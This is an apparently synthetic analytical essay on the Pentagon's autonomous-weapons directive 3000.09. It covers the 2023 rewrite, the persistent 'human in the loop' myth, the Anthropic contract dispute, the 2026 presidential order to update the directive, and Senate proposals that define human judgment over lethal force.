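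The directive deliberately leaves the required level of human judgment open, and the loitering munition shows why that latitude is useful. Over open desert where only enemy armor is moving, a commander's decision to launch it into a marked square may be enough human judgment. On the edge of a town it probably isn't. A rule that a person must approve every strike would treat the two cases alike, and it would rule out defensive weapons that have to react faster than people can. But the directive leaves out the factors that the 2018 paper lists as affecting the right level of judgment. The drafters could have included them without fixing any level, which would have given reviewers more to reason from. Human Rights Watch is right that the text has too little detail here, although, as Just Security points out, its preferred standard, "meaningful human control", is just as ambiguous.

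### The senior review as an example for other states

Steene's published comment on the new directive is brief and favorable. In November 2023, he and Jenks went through the US-drafted guidelines on military AI paragraph by paragraph. Paragraph C calls on senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks explain this means more than general oversight of the armed forces, and they give the directive's two-stage review as an example. They mention that the review has exceptions but not that the deputy secretary can waive it.

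The example doesn't match the guidelines exactly, because the directive covers autonomous weapons with or without AI, while the guidelines cover all military AI, including payroll software. A state that copied the American review as written would examine a radar-hunting drone built without AI. It would examine an AI program that recommends targets to a commander only if the program counted as a weapon system, even though recommending targets is plainly a high-consequence use.

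Steene and Jenks also reject the kind of openness that Human Rights Watch wants. They explain that Paragraph F calls for AI methods and data to be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own defense personnel, not outsiders. The directive likewise calls for transparency to "relevant personnel".

The guidelines no longer include the directive's best-known phrase. The version that the United States presented in February 2023 called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in the CEBRI article. In the version that Steene and Jenks discussed in November, the same paragraph has only "appropriate care", and they don't explain the change.

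## Whether the confusion ended after 2023

The new flowchart and working group made it easier to apply for a senior review. But within months of the rewrite, the Pentagon was refusing to tell the public whether any weapon had gone through such a review.

### Silence about the senior review

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". By October 2023 the department would neither repeat nor correct that statement, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In September 2023 a spokesperson wrote that the department was "always evaluating potential systems" but couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Horowitz had given a similar answer at a technology summit that summer. When DefenseScoop asked whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapons,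 and whether silence was now official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add.

In August one official, a senior expert on autonomy and AI, went slightly further and told the outlet, "We have started that process." The official wouldn't elaborate because the details were classified. The remark may mean that someone had submitted a weapon for review, or only that the new working group had begun to hear questions.

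The official explanation accounts for only part of the silence, because the 2019 statement had given a count without discussing any particular weapon. That count was zero, and Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that it hadn't changed. The later refusal to give a figure could mean that the number had risen or that officials expected it to, but it could also reflect a blanket rule against commenting.

Either way, the silence made it harder to reach the common understanding the Pentagon wanted. An engineer who thinks the Pentagon forbids autonomous weapons would learn more from one announced approval than from a flowchart. The timing was also awkward, because Deputy Secretary Hicks had just launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them needed the review.

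The department was still "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has started to require some information by law. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 has a section titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

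### The rule that officials still cite

Horowitz, the official who had presented the rewrite to the press, was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania by May 2025. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) conceded that the update "did not fully address three myths". Some people still thought the directive banned some or all autonomous weapons, and others thought it regulated research, experiments and prototypes. He considered the most harmful myth to be that a human must be in the loop whenever a weapon attacks. Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders all cited this requirement, although it "doesn't even exist".

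He used the Navy's Phalanx gun to explain the difference between that supposed rule and the real one. Phalanx has protected ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but if more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it fires without anyone approving each shot. People exercise judgment when a commander authorizes the gun's use and when the sailor switches it to automatic.

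Horowitz then applied the same reasoning to weapons that would attack on their own. In one example, a commander sends autonomous aircraft into a war zone to hunt enemy bombers and fire once they identify one. The commander remains accountable for the attack. He thought an autonomous tank would be much harder to justify, because it could meet so many different targets and circumstances that it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission.

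Steene says the error persists because "human in the loop" has two meanings. A human is always in the loop in the sense that a person authorizes every military operation, but a person doesn't necessarily approve each attack within it. Officials may also be thinking of one real human-in-the-loop commitment, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

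Horowitz's admission that his own office's rewrite hadn't worked is persuasive, because he had every reason to claim that it had. It is weaker evidence of how common the error was. His one specific example is an unnamed Air Force official who used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", and Horowitz granted that even this official was talking about the use of force in general. Horowitz also wanted the military to adopt autonomous weapons faster, and he overstated his correction when he wrote that defense policy "does not prohibit or restrict autonomous weapon systems of any sort". Lawfare had made the same overstatement about the original directive.

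### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the difference between what people thought the directive said and what it said became important to Anthropic, a company outside the weapons business. Its model Claude was the first commercial large language model that the government authorized for classified networks, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026). The Pentagon wanted its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The administration called the company a supply-chain risk and cancelled its federal contracts, and Anthropic sued.

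The two sides were arguing over a contract, but the directive affected how much it mattered. The Pentagon's policy allows officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets, so Anthropic's weapons safeguard would have ruled out something the Pentagon permits. If the policy had required a human in the loop, the safeguard would have added little.

"Any lawful use" is also a looser standard than "any use the directive allows". The directive is department policy, which the department can revise without asking Congress, so a vendor that relied on it to keep its model out of certain weapons could lose that protection.

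Even the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" is easy to misunderstand, because the directive's glossary doesn't define it. Phalanx in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive, but many people would not call it fully autonomous, because a sailor is watching and can stop it. A company and a military could agree to exclude "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about which weapons they had excluded.

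### The order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive. The order is one sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad instruction to speed up the use of AI in national security. The same sentence requires an annual review of the directive "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The update must also be consistent with the chain of command and the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

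The memorandum mentions only one of the three reasons for the 2023 rewrite, advances in AI. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it doesn't mention misunderstandings of the directive. If Horowitz is right, the military moves slowly partly because people believe the directive contains rules that it doesn't, and removing actual rules won't correct that belief.

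The memorandum could create a new misunderstanding. It calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and step in to correct it. The 2023 drafters had tried to use the word "control" less because it confused people. A drone that hunts targets after losing its radio link can't be monitored from the ground, so a strict reader could conclude that the president had banned it. The rest of the memorandum suggests that he probably didn't intend to.

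Former officials traced the memorandum to the quarrel with Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Freedberg there was "no other interpretation". Horowitz thought the dispute was clearly reflected in the memorandum's provisions on companies, which order agencies to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against the new policy. Neither man explained in these remarks why the White House also wanted a new version of the directive.

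Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks to American troops. He asked the Pentagon to explain by June 26 how the new version would prevent friendly fire, among other things.

The 90 days ended on September 3. Three weeks earlier, the official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of January 25, 2023, with no amendments. No replacement was publicly known by early December. The department may have finished one without announcing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex, but there is no public text to compare with the 2023 version and no public list of reasons for a change. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that on November 30 the Pentagon set deadlines for steps toward the new command, which it wants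 to begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she lists don't include a new directive.

### Definitions that careful readers still dispute

Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026 that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul. He wrote that people routinely confuse its categories with one another and with terms from elsewhere. Academics tend to ask whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop, terms that match the Pentagon's categories only roughly. Contractors also have an incentive to blur the terms, because they describe their products in whatever language helps them win contracts.

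One of Tan's examples is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. STM disputes this. The same drone could count as autonomous or not under the Pentagon's definition, and to tell which, an outside observer would need to know what the operator had selected before the link was lost.

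Tan's own article shows how easily a reader can misread the directive, which sets out how officials approve autonomous weapons but doesn't record what they have approved. He writes that on a "natural reading" of the directive, the US military doesn't currently authorize the use of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. He adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so, but the directive can't support even this cautious version of the claim.

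Some of the newer problems concern software that isn't obviously a weapon. Tan finds no clear place in the directive for "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

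### The Senate's attempt to define human judgment

The 2023 drafters left the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill, completed on June 10, would write the phrase into law and spell out what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association, a weapon would have to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or shut it down, and keep records of how it selected its targets. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The bill would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement and set up a repository for failures and near misses.

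The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

These provisions would make the standard clearer by making it stricter. One of Horowitz's examples of acceptable human judgment is a missile that finds its target with computer vision and can't be overruled after launch. That missile would fail if the Senate's language means that someone must be able to intervene throughout an attack, but it might pass if a built-in self-destruct timer counts as a way to shut it down. The bill wouldn't require a person to approve each shot, as people wrongly believe the directive does, but it would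 move the law somewhat closer to that rule. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

### Unclear wording or a rule nobody looked up

Unclear wording is one of the causes of the continuing confusion. It explains why people who have read the definitions closely still can't agree on how to apply them to drone swarms, target groups and planning software. Better drafting could settle some of these cases.

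The directive's old wording is a poor explanation for the human-in-the-loop error. The phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither version. Colonel Pelini made the mistake in 2021, and Horowitz found officials making it in 2025, after his office had rewritten the text partly to prevent such mistakes. If the old wording had been the main cause, the new wording should have helped more. It seems more likely that people learned the rule from colleagues and speeches and never checked it.

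The directive's wording probably contributes to the continuing error, though. Horowitz admits that "human judgment" and "human in the loop" sound similar, and someone summarizing the policy from memory could easily confuse the two. The drafters could have added a sentence stating that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each engagement. Officials who never open the document wouldn't see it, but their colleagues could quote it to them.

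### Revision after three and a half years

Trump ordered the update about three years and four months after the 2023 version took effect. Under the ten-year rule that governed the earlier rewrite, the next update would have been due in January 2033, but the rule did not prevent an earlier revision.

An annual review has precedent. The disputed language stayed in place through a decade of annual checks before 2023, and a review can end without changes. The president's order for a review is new, as is the order's link to the progress of AI.

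Frequent revisions would cause problems too. Years can pass between a weapon's two approvals, so a company could design a weapon to satisfy one version of the directive and then have to field it under another. The Pentagon would also have to explain each new version to people who had misunderstood the last one.

A presidential deadline may not get the directive updated any faster. The 2023 directive was also late, and if the department hasn't issued the update Trump ordered, it was already three months overdue by early December.
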